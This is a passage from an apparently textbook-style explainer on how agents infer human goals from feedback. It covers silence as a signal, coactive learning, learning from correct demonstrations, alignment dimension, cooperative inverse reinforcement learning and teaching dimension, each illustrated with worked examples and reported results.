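If feedback is communication, silence can carry a message too. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model a human who judges each action right or wrong and misjudges it with probability ε. The human then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action they judge right, and μ₋ after one they judge wrong. Otherwise they praise or punish it. This gives

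P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

If ε = 0.05 and a human mostly rewards, with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9 for example, silence follows 14% of right actions and 86% of wrong ones, so it is evidence of about 6 to 1 that the action was wrong. If the human mostly punishes and the two values are swapped, silence is evidence by the same ratio that the action was right. If the human comments equally often on right and wrong actions, silence carries no information. Praise is evidence of 19 to 1 that the action was right in all three cases.

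Loftin and colleagues tested how these assumptions affect learning time, using simulated humans and a 15 by 15 grid. Each goal combined one of 48 destinations with one of four rules about which obstacles to avoid, so there were 192 possible goals. The table gives the average number of steps before the agent rated the true goal most probable.

| Human's habit | Agent assumes equal comment | Agent assumes mostly reward | Agent assumes mostly punishment | Agent infers the habit |
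|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments equally on both | 46.7 | 67.3 | 65.6 | 44.4 |
| Mostly rewards | 152.8 | 65 | Most runs fail | 68.7 |
| Mostly punishes | 190.9 | Most runs fail | 51.3 | 76.2 |

Ignoring silence is safe but slow. When the human has a one-sided habit, an agent that ignores silence takes two to four times as many steps as one that assumes the correct habit. Assuming the opposite habit is far worse, because the agent takes each silence after a wrong action as approval, and more of the same feedback strengthens the error. In the top row, the human comments on nearly everything and leaves few silences to misread, so the differences are within the experiment's margin of error.

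The last column shows that the agent does not need to know the habit in advance. Once explicit feedback shows the right action in some situations, the agent can check how often silence followed right and wrong actions there, and use that to interpret silence elsewhere. Learning the habit this way took about 6% more steps than knowing it in advance when the human mostly rewards, and about 49% more when the human mostly punishes, although the margins of error overlap in both cases.

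The number of steps is also a different measure from the amount of human effort. When the agent's assumption about the human was correct, a human who mostly punished had to comment only 11 times on average, compared with 51 times for one who mostly rewarded. The agent makes fewer mistakes as it improves, so a human who mostly punishes comments less and less often.

People differed in how they used reward and punishment. Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a simulated dog to chase away rats that approached from 12 points around the screen. They classed a session as mostly reward if the trainer commented on more than half of the correct actions and less than half of the incorrect ones, and as mostly punishment if the reverse was true. Of 227 sessions, 125 were mostly reward, 93 had frequent comments of both kinds, 6 were mostly punishment and 3 had little feedback. But the researchers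 had recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training groups, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad is a common method. Among paid workers recruited online, 86% of sessions in the first three studies had frequent comments of both kinds and 11% were mostly reward. An agent therefore can't safely assume that one group's habits apply to everyone.

In the first volunteer study, an agent that used this probabilistic model but ignored silence learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two agents that treated feedback as numbers. In the second study, where more of the volunteers had experience with dogs, the agent that inferred the human's habit succeeded in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the one that ignored silence. The model assumes that a habit stays fixed. Most people kept to one, but some began with rewards and added punishments once they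 thought the dog should know what to do, which changed the meaning of silence partway through.

### Slightly better options

An agent that receives only praise and punishment learns how well it did but isn't shown a better option. In coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012), the human responds to the agent's proposal with a better one, which need not be the best possible. For example, a person gives this kind of feedback by moving a useful search result up a few places.

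A number α between 0 and 1 measures how much of the possible improvement the human supplies. If the agent's proposal is worth 0.2 and the best is worth 1, a human with α = 1 returns something worth 1, and a human with α = 0.1 returns something worth at least 0.28.

As in feature matching, the agent assumes that the human's goal is a weighted sum of each option's features. It keeps an estimate w of the weights, starting from zero, and proposes the option that scores highest under w. When the human returns a better option, the agent adds that option's features to w and subtracts those of its proposal.

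The regret bound follows from two facts about w. Suppose that the feature lists and the human's true weights, treated as vectors, have length at most 1. Each update then has length at most 2. It also never points in the same direction as w, because the agent's proposal already had the highest score under w. After T rounds, w therefore has length at most 2√T. Meanwhile, the component of w along the true weights grows each round by exactly the value that the human added. All the human's improvements together can therefore be worth at most 2√T. Each is at least α times what the agent lost by not proposing the best option, so

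total regret ≤ 2√T / α

After 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 200 for α = 1 and 2,000 for a human who is a tenth as helpful (α = 0.1). To guarantee an average loss below 0.1 per round, the agent needs just over 400 rounds with the first human and just over 40,000, a hundred times as many, with the second.

Even when α = 1, the agent may need more than one round to learn, because each round can bring a new request and the agent has to work out from earlier corrections what the human would want. The agent does not need to know α, which appears only in the analysis. If the human sometimes helps less than α specifies, or makes things worse, the bound grows by the total shortfall divided by α, so the same shortfall increases the bound more when α is small.

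### One correct answer per question

Sometimes the human supplies a good answer without looking at the agent's. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this for questions with many correct answers, such as a maths problem with many valid solutions. A candidate goal specifies which answers are correct for each question. In each round, the agent answers a question and then sees one correct answer, but it never finds out whether its own answer was also correct.

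Littlestone's strategy of choosing what most of the surviving goals accept can be very slow here, because a mistake no longer has to eliminate half of them. Suppose there are 16 candidate goals, of which 15 accept tea and 14 accept coffee, and the true goal accepts only coffee. The agent brings tea, and the human responds by showing it coffee, which eliminates only the two goals that don't accept coffee. If later requests follow the same pattern, the agent makes seven mistakes, one for every two goals eliminated. With 1,024 goals, it could make 511 mistakes.

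Joshi and colleagues reduce the number of mistakes to log₂ N for N goals, which is 4 for 16 goals and 10 for 1,024. Every goal starts with a weight of 1. For each possible answer, the agent adds up the weights of the goals that accept it, then chooses the answer with the highest total. It still discards goals that rule out the human's answer, and it doubles the weight of any remaining goal that rules out its own answer, even though it does not know whether that answer was wrong.

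The total weight never rises. The agent's answer had at least as much support as the human's, so the goals that lose their weight had at least as much as the goals whose weight doubles. The agent never discards the true goal, and each real mistake doubles that goal's weight. After k such mistakes its weight is 2ᵏ, which cannot exceed the starting total of N.

If the questions are drawn at random, the agent can turn this into a rule for new questions. With m demonstrations from a human who is always correct, its error rate is of the order of log N / m. Squaring N, the number of goals, therefore only doubles the number of demonstrations needed, and the number of possible answers does not affect it. If the human is sometimes wrong, the agent can still come close to the human's success rate, but the number of demonstrations needed may grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the tolerated gap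 between the two success rates. An agent that may offer k answers at once, and needs only one of them to be correct, makes at most log N mistakes, with the logarithm in base k + 1. With 1,024 goals and three answers at a time, it makes at most five mistakes.

Developers usually train language models on demonstrations by maximum likelihood, choosing the model that makes the human's answers most probable. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail when the agent knows only a list of possible goals and not how the human picks among correct answers. Suppose that only answer A is ever correct under one goal, while both A and B are correct under the other, and the human always gives A. Both goals fit the data perfectly, so maximum likelihood allows the agent to answer B to a new question, even though A is the sensible choice because it is correct under both goals.

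An agent can still fail if it assumes that the human is equally likely to give any correct answer. If the human always gives the one answer that two goals have in common, the agent will favour the goal with fewer correct answers. When that is the wrong goal, nearly all the agent's answers may be wrong, however many demonstrations it sees. These are constructed cases, and maximum likelihood works well when the human's way of choosing answers belongs to a small set that the agent knows.

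### The value of knowing about one's mistakes

Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, compare three amounts of feedback. The agent sees either one correct answer, one correct answer and whether its own was correct, or all the correct answers. For each amount, they find exactly how many mistakes the best deterministic agent makes in the worst case, even with infinitely many candidate goals. More feedback never increases that number, and with N candidate goals it is at most log₂ N for all three. The agent can avoid all mistakes only if every question has an answer that is correct under every candidate goal.

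The three kinds of feedback differ much more when none of the candidate goals is exactly right. For example, an agent might face the same question every round, with possible answers 1, 2 and 3, and consider three candidate goals that each rule out a different answer. If one of these goals is true, the agent makes at most one mistake, because it can copy the first answer the human shows it.

Now suppose that the correct answers change from round to round. The human shows each of the three answers a third of the time, always truthfully. When the human shows 1, only 1 is correct, and when the human shows 2 or 3, both 2 and 3 are correct but 1 is not. The goal that rules out answer 1 is then wrong in a third of the rounds, while an agent that answers 1 at least a third of the time is wrong in at least four ninths of them. The agent could do better by avoiding 1, but it would see the same thing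 if 2 or 3 were the answer to avoid, so the answer it gives most often may be the bad one.

The agent's regret compared with the best candidate goal can therefore reach at least T/9 over T rounds, or about 111 extra mistakes in a thousand rounds. If the human reveals the full set of correct answers, the expected regret is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, for any number of rounds. If the agent sees one correct answer and gets one extra bit per round telling it whether its own answer was correct, regret grows no faster than roughly √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

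### Which sets of goals an agent can learn

The bounds that depend on log N give no guarantee when there are infinitely many candidate goals. Hanneke and colleagues study which infinite sets of candidate goals still allow an agent to learn. In their setting, an existing model produces k candidate answers to each question, and each answer is good with probability at least γ. During training, a human marks the good ones. The agent must then pick a good answer from a new batch without help.

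They define the alignment dimension of a set of goals using pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair respond to the same question. The dimension is at least d if there are d pairs such that, for each of the 2ᵈ ways to choose a winner from every pair, some goal in the set accepts all the winners and rejects all the losers. The agent can learn to pick good answers if and only if the dimension is finite.

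The storeroom from earlier, where the human wants exactly one of 16 objects, has dimension 1. Two pairs would require a goal that accepts two different objects, but each goal accepts only one. If the human instead has an independent preference between two answers to each of 20 questions, the dimension is 20. With infinitely many such questions, the dimension is infinite, because the agent can't use what it learns about one question to predict the human's preference on the next.

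Even an infinite set of goals can have dimension zero. Suppose there are infinitely many questions, each with two answers. The first answer is always good, and the second may or may not be, independently for each question. No finite amount of feedback reveals every question where the second answer is good, but the agent can act well without identifying the goal. It can pick the first answer whenever that answer is in the batch of candidates. If only the second appears, it must be good, provided that the batch contains a good answer.

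When the dimension is finite, the agent learns to compare a good answer with a bad one, then runs a tournament that compares every candidate with every other. If every comparison between a good and a bad answer is correct, a good answer wins the tournament, because with B bad answers in the batch, each good answer wins at least B comparisons and each bad answer wins at most B − 1.

For an error rate of ε, the number of candidates k has to be at least (1/γ) ln(2/ε), and the number of training questions is of the order of

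(k²/ε) × (d + log(1/δ))

up to logarithmic factors. If half the model's answers are good and ε is 0.1, six candidates are enough. If only a tenth are good, the agent needs 30, and the number of training questions grows about 25-fold.

These results assume that the human marks every candidate as good or bad and never makes a mistake. Developers more often collect a single comparison between two answers, with noise of the kind the Bradley-Terry model describes. Hanneke and colleagues leave open which sets of goals an agent can learn from such comparisons.

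## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

An agent that learns by watching someone make coffee every morning might learn to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the human. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) solves this by making the human's reward the agent's objective from the start, even if the agent knows little about that reward. A second, harder problem is that making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A human who wanted the agent to learn would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and let it try, even if the first cups were undrinkable. Standard inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for such teaching because it assumes a literal human, who acts to maximize reward without trying to teach.

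Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) treats the human and the agent as two players in a game with a shared reward, also called an assistance game.

### The game

The game starts with a state of the world and a goal θ drawn from a prior that both players know. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state s, the human chooses an action a_H and the agent chooses an action a_A, and each sees what the other did. Both receive the reward r_θ(s, a_H, a_A). The probabilities of the next state depend on the current state and the two actions. The discount factor γ applies as before.

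A solution is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the agent. Both can depend on everything that has happened so far, but only the human's can also depend on θ. The best pair maximizes expected discounted reward under the prior.

This reward has no separate term for teaching or learning. The human teaches only when a better-informed agent will gain more reward than is lost by teaching, and the agent asks or experiments only when the answer is useful enough to justify the effort.

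Inverse reinforcement learning is the agent's best response in the special case where the human first demonstrates a task exactly as an expert would alone, and the agent then acts without supervision. In that case, the agent should follow Ramachandran and Amir's rule and maximise the average reward under its posterior. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove, with a small example about office supplies, that the human's best response to such an agent is sometimes to stop behaving like an expert.

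### Paperclips and staples

A human wants some mix of paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human moves once, making two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The agent sees this and then moves once, making 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

For an expert working alone, two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is worth 1. The expert therefore makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. When θ is exactly 0.5, all three options are worth the same, and in the example the expert makes one of each.

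If the agent expects this behaviour, its posterior over θ after seeing two staples is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 67.5, 50 of each item are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the agent makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips after seeing two paperclips. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5. Then 50 of each are worth 50 and 90 of either item are worth only 45, so it makes 50 of each.

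A human who knows how the agent will respond is really choosing among three totals.

| Human makes | Agent makes | Together | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | 92 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | 51 of each | 51 |
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | 92 paperclips | 92θ |

Making 51 paperclips and 51 staples beats making 92 staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446. It beats making 92 paperclips when 51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, uses these comparisons to derive the human's best policy, which is to make one paperclip and one staple whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

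At θ = 0.49, an expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. If the human makes one of each instead, the human's items are worth 0.02 less, but the agent then makes fifty of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total rises from 46.92 to 51.

Averaged over all values of θ, the pair earns 69.00 if the human acts as an expert and about 69.27 if the human teaches. The gain is small because the two policies differ for only 11% of goals. Even if the agent knew θ exactly, the average would be only 69.28. The agent learns from the human's single move which of three ranges θ lies in, and that is almost as useful as knowing its exact value.

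If the human taught too much, by making one of each whenever θ was in the middle third, the average would fall to 68.11, which is worse than with no teaching.

The agent does not need to know that the human is teaching. If it did, it would infer from the human making one of each that θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. The mean would still be 0.5, so the agent would still make fifty of each. Each player's policy is therefore the best response to the other's, which Hadfield-Menell calls a pedagogic equilibrium.

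### Demonstrations that cover more ground

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether teaching helps in a larger problem by simulating a robot moving on a grid. For the first half of the time, the human steered the robot, starting from the centre of the map. The robot then started from a random position and steered on its own. The reward at each position was a weighted sum of either 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a particular point on the map, and the robot had to learn the weights. It used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes the human is a noisy expert.

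An expert drives straight to the most rewarding place and stays there. The agent learns where that place is and little else, which is not much help when it starts somewhere far away. An instructive human chooses the path τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) lists the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ lists the totals the agent would expect, on average, from a human with goal θ. The first term is the reward the human collects while demonstrating. The second penalises paths that would mislead the agent, and η sets the balance between the two terms. In one example with two rewarding areas, the instructive human visited both.

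The experiment compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn sets of weights. Lower numbers are better throughout.

| Features | Demonstration | Agent's regret | Error in the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Expert | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| 3 | Instructive | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Expert | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| 10 | Instructive | 4.3 | 13.3 |

With three features, the instructive demonstrations nearly eliminated the regret. With ten, they cut it by 73%, although the error in the inferred reward fell by only 13%. The agent can learn enough from one path to act much better, even though it cannot learn all ten weights. But the simulated human had a large advantage over a real one because it knew exactly which algorithm the agent was running.

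Learning also depends on how reliably the agent expects the human to pursue the goal, which maximum-entropy IRL represents with a parameter similar to β. In a follow-up, the instructive human's demonstrations led to the least regret when this parameter was intermediate. An agent that expects random behaviour cannot learn anything from a demonstration. If the agent expects perfection, the same path is best for many goals, and the human cannot show which of them is right. Mistakes help to tell such goals apart, as they do in Bayesian IRL, but only if the agent expects some.

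### Why the posterior is all the agent needs to remember

Each player moves only once in the office-supplies game. Longer games look much harder to solve, because the human should consider what the agent believes, the agent should consider what the human thinks it believes, and so on. For cooperative games in which each player has private observations, the time needed to compute the best policies can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

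CIRL avoids the worst of this because the only private information is the human's knowledge of the goal, θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore turn the two-player game into a problem for one decision maker, an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the human a table listing an action for every possible goal. The human looks up the true goal and takes the action listed for it. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, and the players can carry out any of its plans without it, since each can work out what the instructions would have been.

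The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which part of the state, here θ, is hidden. An optimal policy for a POMDP depends on the past only through the current probabilities of the hidden states. The coordinator sees exactly what the agent sees, so those probabilities are the agent's posterior. So there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the agent uses only the current state and its posterior, and the human uses only these and θ. With 16 possible goals, the agent can store 16 probabilities instead of the full history, even after a thousand rounds.

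The coordinator still has far too many tables to choose from at each step. With |A_H| possible human actions and |Θ| possible goals, there are |A_H|^|Θ| tables. For example, 4 actions and 16 goals give 4¹⁶ tables, or about 4.3 billion.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to skip the tables. Planning algorithms for POMDPs work backwards from the last step. By the time they evaluate a plan for the agent, they already know how the agent would respond to each human action and what that response would be worth under each goal. The human knows the goal, so the best human action is simply the one with the highest value. If V_σ(s, θ) is the value of plan σ in state s when the goal is θ, then

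V_σ(s, θ) = max over a_H of { r_θ(s, a_H, a_A) + γ E[V_σ′(s′, θ)] }

where a_A is the agent's next action under σ, σ′ is the rest of the plan once the agent has seen a_H, and E is the average over possible next states s′. For 16 goals and 4 actions, this takes 64 evaluations for each plan and state, and the planner never has to list the 4.3 billion tables. The result is still optimal.

The experiment timed both methods on a cooking game, including a version with two ingredients, in which the agent doesn't know which recipe the human wants.

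| Possible recipes | Standard method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The same idea speeds up approximate planners, which used it to solve a game with about 10¹⁰ states. It also works when the human makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends on its value. The planner then averages over the actions the human might take instead of taking the maximum.

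### Teaching by doing, and by doing nothing

In the cooking game, the human teaches the agent while doing part of the work. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich, which needs two units of bread and one of meat, or a soup, which needs one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each round, the human and the agent can each prepare one unit or do nothing. The agent first prepares meat, which both recipes need.

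A literal human chooses at random among the ingredients that are useful for the recipe, which are bread and meat for a sandwich, and bread, meat and tomatoes for soup. This human picks bread with probability 1/2 when making a sandwich and 1/3 when making soup, so an agent that sees bread gives the sandwich a probability of only 60%. In the solution that Malik and colleagues computed, a human who wants soup always prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing.

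Doing nothing would make no sense for a cook working alone, but here it clearly signals that the human wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. It also need not delay the meal, since two cooks can prepare four units in two rounds and a sandwich needs only three. Across games with different numbers of recipes, the cooperative pair always made the right dish, while the pair with a literal human failed up to half the time.

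Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, had already studied a similar game with a human who teaches but makes mistakes. Their human is Boltzmann-rational, but the value of an action includes its effect on the agent's beliefs:

P(a_H | s, b, a_A, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_A; θ))

Here b is the agent's current posterior, and Q is the total reward the pair can expect after these actions when the goal is θ. The agent uses the same formula as its model of the human when it updates b. The definition is therefore circular, because the human's choice depends on what the agent will infer from it, and the agent's inference depends on how the human chooses. A solution is a fixed point, where the human's choices and the agent's inferences are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues find such solutions by working backwards from the end of the game. They call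 the agent's side of the solution pragmatic, after the way a listener works out what a speaker means from what the speaker chose to say.

In one example, the agent initially believes that the human wants salad, but the human wants soup. On the second turn, the human waits. A literal agent learns too little from this, and the meal fails. A pragmatic agent infers from the same wait that the human doesn't want salad, because someone who did would have added spinach, and it switches to soup.

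With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

| Human's reliability | Literal human and agent | Pedagogic human and pragmatic agent |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never errs | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helps little when the human acts almost at random. When the human is moderately reliable, it helps so much that an error-prone teacher with β = 2.5 does about as well as a literal human who never makes a mistake.

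In these simulations the human follows the assumed formula exactly. Malik and colleagues also paired different kinds of human with agents that had planned for different kinds. Averaged over the agents, the pair succeeded 94% of the time with a faultless pedagogic human and 91% with a noisy one, compared with 70% and 41% for literal humans. Mistakes reduced success much less when the human was pedagogic, and whether the human taught mattered more than which human model the agent had used. A later section covers what happens when an agent expects teaching from someone who does not teach.

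It is less certain whether real people teach this way. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people played the cooking game with two agents. The experimenters described one as a "student" that expected to be taught and the other as an "observer" that would learn by watching. The agents did equally well with two, three or four recipes, but the student did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 people preferred the student. Many participants said they had behaved the same way with both agents, and one of them had picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that people may teach without prompting, but the group was small, mostly technical, and knew that one of the agents was there to be taught.

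### Agreeing on what a signal means

The theory's optimal pairs assume that the human and the agent have agreed on a joint strategy, but real humans and agents have not. A game can have several solutions, and a human following one may work poorly with an agent following another.

Fisac and colleagues give the example of a human who can press a blue or a red button to tell the agent which of two objects to pick up, one blue and one red. The obvious convention is that each button means the object of the same color, but the reverse works equally well if both players expect it, and neither then has a reason to change. Their formula also has a third fixed point, where the agent ignores the buttons. The human then gains nothing by pressing one rather than the other and presses at random, so the agent is right to ignore them. If the right object is worth 1, the wrong one 0, and β = 2, the pair succeeds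 88% of the time under either convention and 50% of the time at the third fixed point.

The same problem arises with paperclips and staples. The human could make two paperclips to ask for staples, and two staples to ask for paperclips. If the agent understood this reversed code, the pair would earn 68.28 on average, only about 1 less than with the natural code, because the human's two items are worth so little compared with the agent's 90. But if the human used the natural code and the agent interpreted it using the reversed one, the average would drop to 24.80.

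Hadfield-Menell describes a case in which a human and an agent can get stuck with the worse of two solutions. The human demonstrates a route across terrain without lava, and the agent must later decide whether to enter terrain with lava. The human may like or dislike lava, and can demonstrate either of two equally good routes. If the human picks between them at random, the agent learns nothing about lava, and neither player can do better by changing policy alone. If they had agreed that one route means "lava is good" and the other "lava is bad", the agent would always choose correctly, and the human would not have to take a worse route.

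Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the objection. They describe the optimal pair as the best that two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human saw θ, and say that computing it is not the same as solving the game. They write that programming both players to follow a set strategy is "clearly infeasible in reality", although the calculation might help to train people to teach better. They leave for future work the question of how two independent players come to respond well to each other.

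Some of their results need much less agreement. In the office-supplies and grid examples, only the human adapts. The agent interprets the human as an expert and doesn't need to know that the human is teaching, though the human has to know how the agent learns. Fisac and colleagues add that people are good at settling on the convention that stands out, such as blue for blue. Signals that also advance the task are safer too, because a human who prepares tomatoes is probably making something with tomatoes, whatever the agent assumes about teaching.

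### From a few recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

Earlier work solved assistance games only with fewer than 20 possible goals, according to *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025). The paper's own game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ and takes place in a version of Minecraft, a computer game about building with blocks. Only the human sees the plan of the house, but both the human and the agent can place and break blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions. Each correct block earns 1 point, and each wrong one loses 1.

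If all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses were equally likely, an agent would need 1,329 yes-or-no answers to identify the right one. But it can be useful before then, because digging out a foundation requires hardly any knowledge of the plan, and most houses have walls of even height.

Laidlaw and colleagues fix a human model and look for the agent's best response to it, rather than computing a joint strategy. This problem is again a POMDP. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, did badly at it. Early in training most of the agent's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses the history so far to estimate the probability of each type of block at each position, and to predict the human's next action. The agent then plans by simulating possible sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess.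 The block probabilities serve as an approximate posterior over houses, which are too numerous to list.

The human model was based on recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions. Two models that relied on reward alone, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational, predicted people's actions poorly. They also worked too fast, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model that combines imitation of the recordings with planning. These findings are a reason for caution about the results from the cooking games, where every simulated human was some kind of reward maximiser.

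Working alone, the simulated human placed or broke 245 blocks per house. With AssistanceZero's help, the number fell to 179, and the agent built 26% of the house. An agent trained to imitate a human helper reduced the number only to 241 and built 3% of the house. Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating agent and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it had put several blocks in the wrong place and the person broke one or two, it broke the rest of the misplaced blocks.

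The human model does not account for the agent's beliefs, so unlike Fisac's, it does not include deliberate teaching. It may still reproduce some teaching from the recordings, since in half of them a person was building with a helper who could not see the plan.

### Computing time and the number of interactions

The theorems about CIRL mostly concern how long it takes to compute a good strategy, and they don't establish how many times the human has to act before the agent understands the goal. When Malik and colleagues cut the planning time from 395 seconds to 0.11, the human's part in the resulting strategy stayed the same length. The thousands of games that a planner simulates also require no human effort. The drop from 245 blocks to 179 does save human effort, but it was measured on one kind of task and gives no bound for others.

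Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, measure learning in episodes and regret instead. At the start of each episode, the agent announces its policy and the human responds to it. For example, the agent might choose which doors to unlock in a maze while the human walks to a target unknown to the agent. They don't need to agree on a strategy beforehand, because the human can see the agent's policy. Each choice of doors also gives the human a different maze, so the human's response can give the agent new constraints on the reward. When the human responds optimally, the agent's average regret per episode shrinks towards zero under mild assumptions. A later section covers how fast an agent can learn by choosing the human's tasks.

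Ananthakrishnan and colleagues bound the regret of a human and an agent who have to develop their own code for communicating through the human's actions. In each round the human, whose goal may have changed, takes one action. The agent sees the action, responds, and then sees the reward. The pair learns what the human's actions should mean, rather than what the human wants in the long run.

Even with unlimited experience, finding the best code can be too hard to compute. With 16 goals and 4 actions for each player, there are 4²⁰ pairs of policies, or about a trillion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare the players' reward with 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of policies would have earned. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in general, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has a fast randomised algorithm.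 They reach 63% because another signal adds less to a code that already contains more useful signals, and efficient methods with that guarantee already existed for problems with such diminishing returns.

Against this lower standard, regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^(3/4) when the human works out a good code and rarely changes it, while the agent keeps adjusting its responses to whatever earns the most reward. If the two can agree beforehand on how to communicate a change of code through a sequence of actions, the agent no longer has to discover each change by trial and error, and the rate improves to about √T. No algorithm can do better than √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

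With the agreed code, the pair needs about 100 times as many rounds to cut the bound on average regret per round to a tenth, compared with about 10,000 times as many without it. Whether a pair can achieve the faster rate without prior agreement is an open question, as is the rate for long interactions in which one goal governs many successive moves, such as building a house or cooking a meal.

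## How few examples a helpful teacher needs

When the agent in the storeroom proposes a wrong object, the human can truthfully respond by showing it either that object or the wanted one, since the proposal and the truth differ only on those two. As before, if the human picks between them at random, the agent makes about two wrong proposals on average. A helpful human shows the wanted object at once, so the agent makes at most one. An adversarial human always shows the proposed object, so the agent learns only that its proposal was wrong and can make as many as 15 wrong proposals.

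For many other lists of goals, an agent also learns much faster from random counterexamples than from adversarial ones. Angluin and Dohrn prove in *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (2017) that an agent facing any N goals needs at most log₂ N proposals on average if the human picks counterexamples at random from a known distribution. With 1,024 goals that is 10 proposals, while an adversarial human can force 1,023 wrong ones on some lists. A simpler method based on majority votes, from *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (2018), has a bound 2.41 times as large, or about 24 proposals.

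The agent can learn quickly even if the human's choice isn't random. If the human always shows the lower-numbered of the two objects, the agent can start by proposing number 16, the highest. If that is wrong, the wanted object has a lower number, so the human shows it. Braverman and colleagues call a human's choice symmetric if swapping the proposal and the truth wouldn't change it. The adversarial human's choice isn't symmetric, because they always show the object the agent proposed.

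Symmetry helps because every goal on the agent's list agrees with either the proposal or the human's true goal about the object shown. The counterexample rules out the goals that agree with the proposal. If the proposal and the true goal changed places, it would rule out all the others, so the shares ruled out in the two cases add up to 1. When the agent proposes object 3 and the human wants object 5, for instance, seeing object 3 rules out 1/16 of the goals and seeing object 5 rules out 15/16. Choosing a proposal is therefore like playing a game that favours neither side, so the agent can randomise its proposals to rule out at least half the goals on average, whatever the true goal is.

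Braverman and colleagues use a game of this kind to prove a stronger result. With any symmetric human, the average number of proposals is at most proportional to the best possible mistake bound for the same goals. In the storeroom, that bound is 1 regardless of the number of objects. If each question has k possible answers and the human points out a wrong answer without correcting it, the number of proposals can grow by a factor of about k log k.

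These guarantees need a finite list of goals. A storeroom might instead hold infinitely many numbered objects, with the human half as likely to pick each object as the one before it. If the agent proposes object 3 and the human wants object 23, the human is about a million times as likely to show object 3 as object 23. With 16 objects, the agent could start from the rarely shown end of the list, but an infinite list has no end. No single bound on the average number of proposals holds for every goal in this case. *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (2023) shows that a bound is possible if the goal is also random and the average is taken over goals as well.

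### Teaching dimension

A human can also teach without waiting for proposals, by holding up objects and saying whether they want each one. Goldman and Kearns (1995) introduced the teaching dimension to measure how many examples this takes, and *A Note on Hardness of Computing Recursive Teaching Dimension* (Manurangsi, 2023) restates the definition. A teaching set for a goal is a set of examples that fits that goal and no other goal on the list. The teaching dimension is the size of the smallest teaching set for the goal that needs the most examples.

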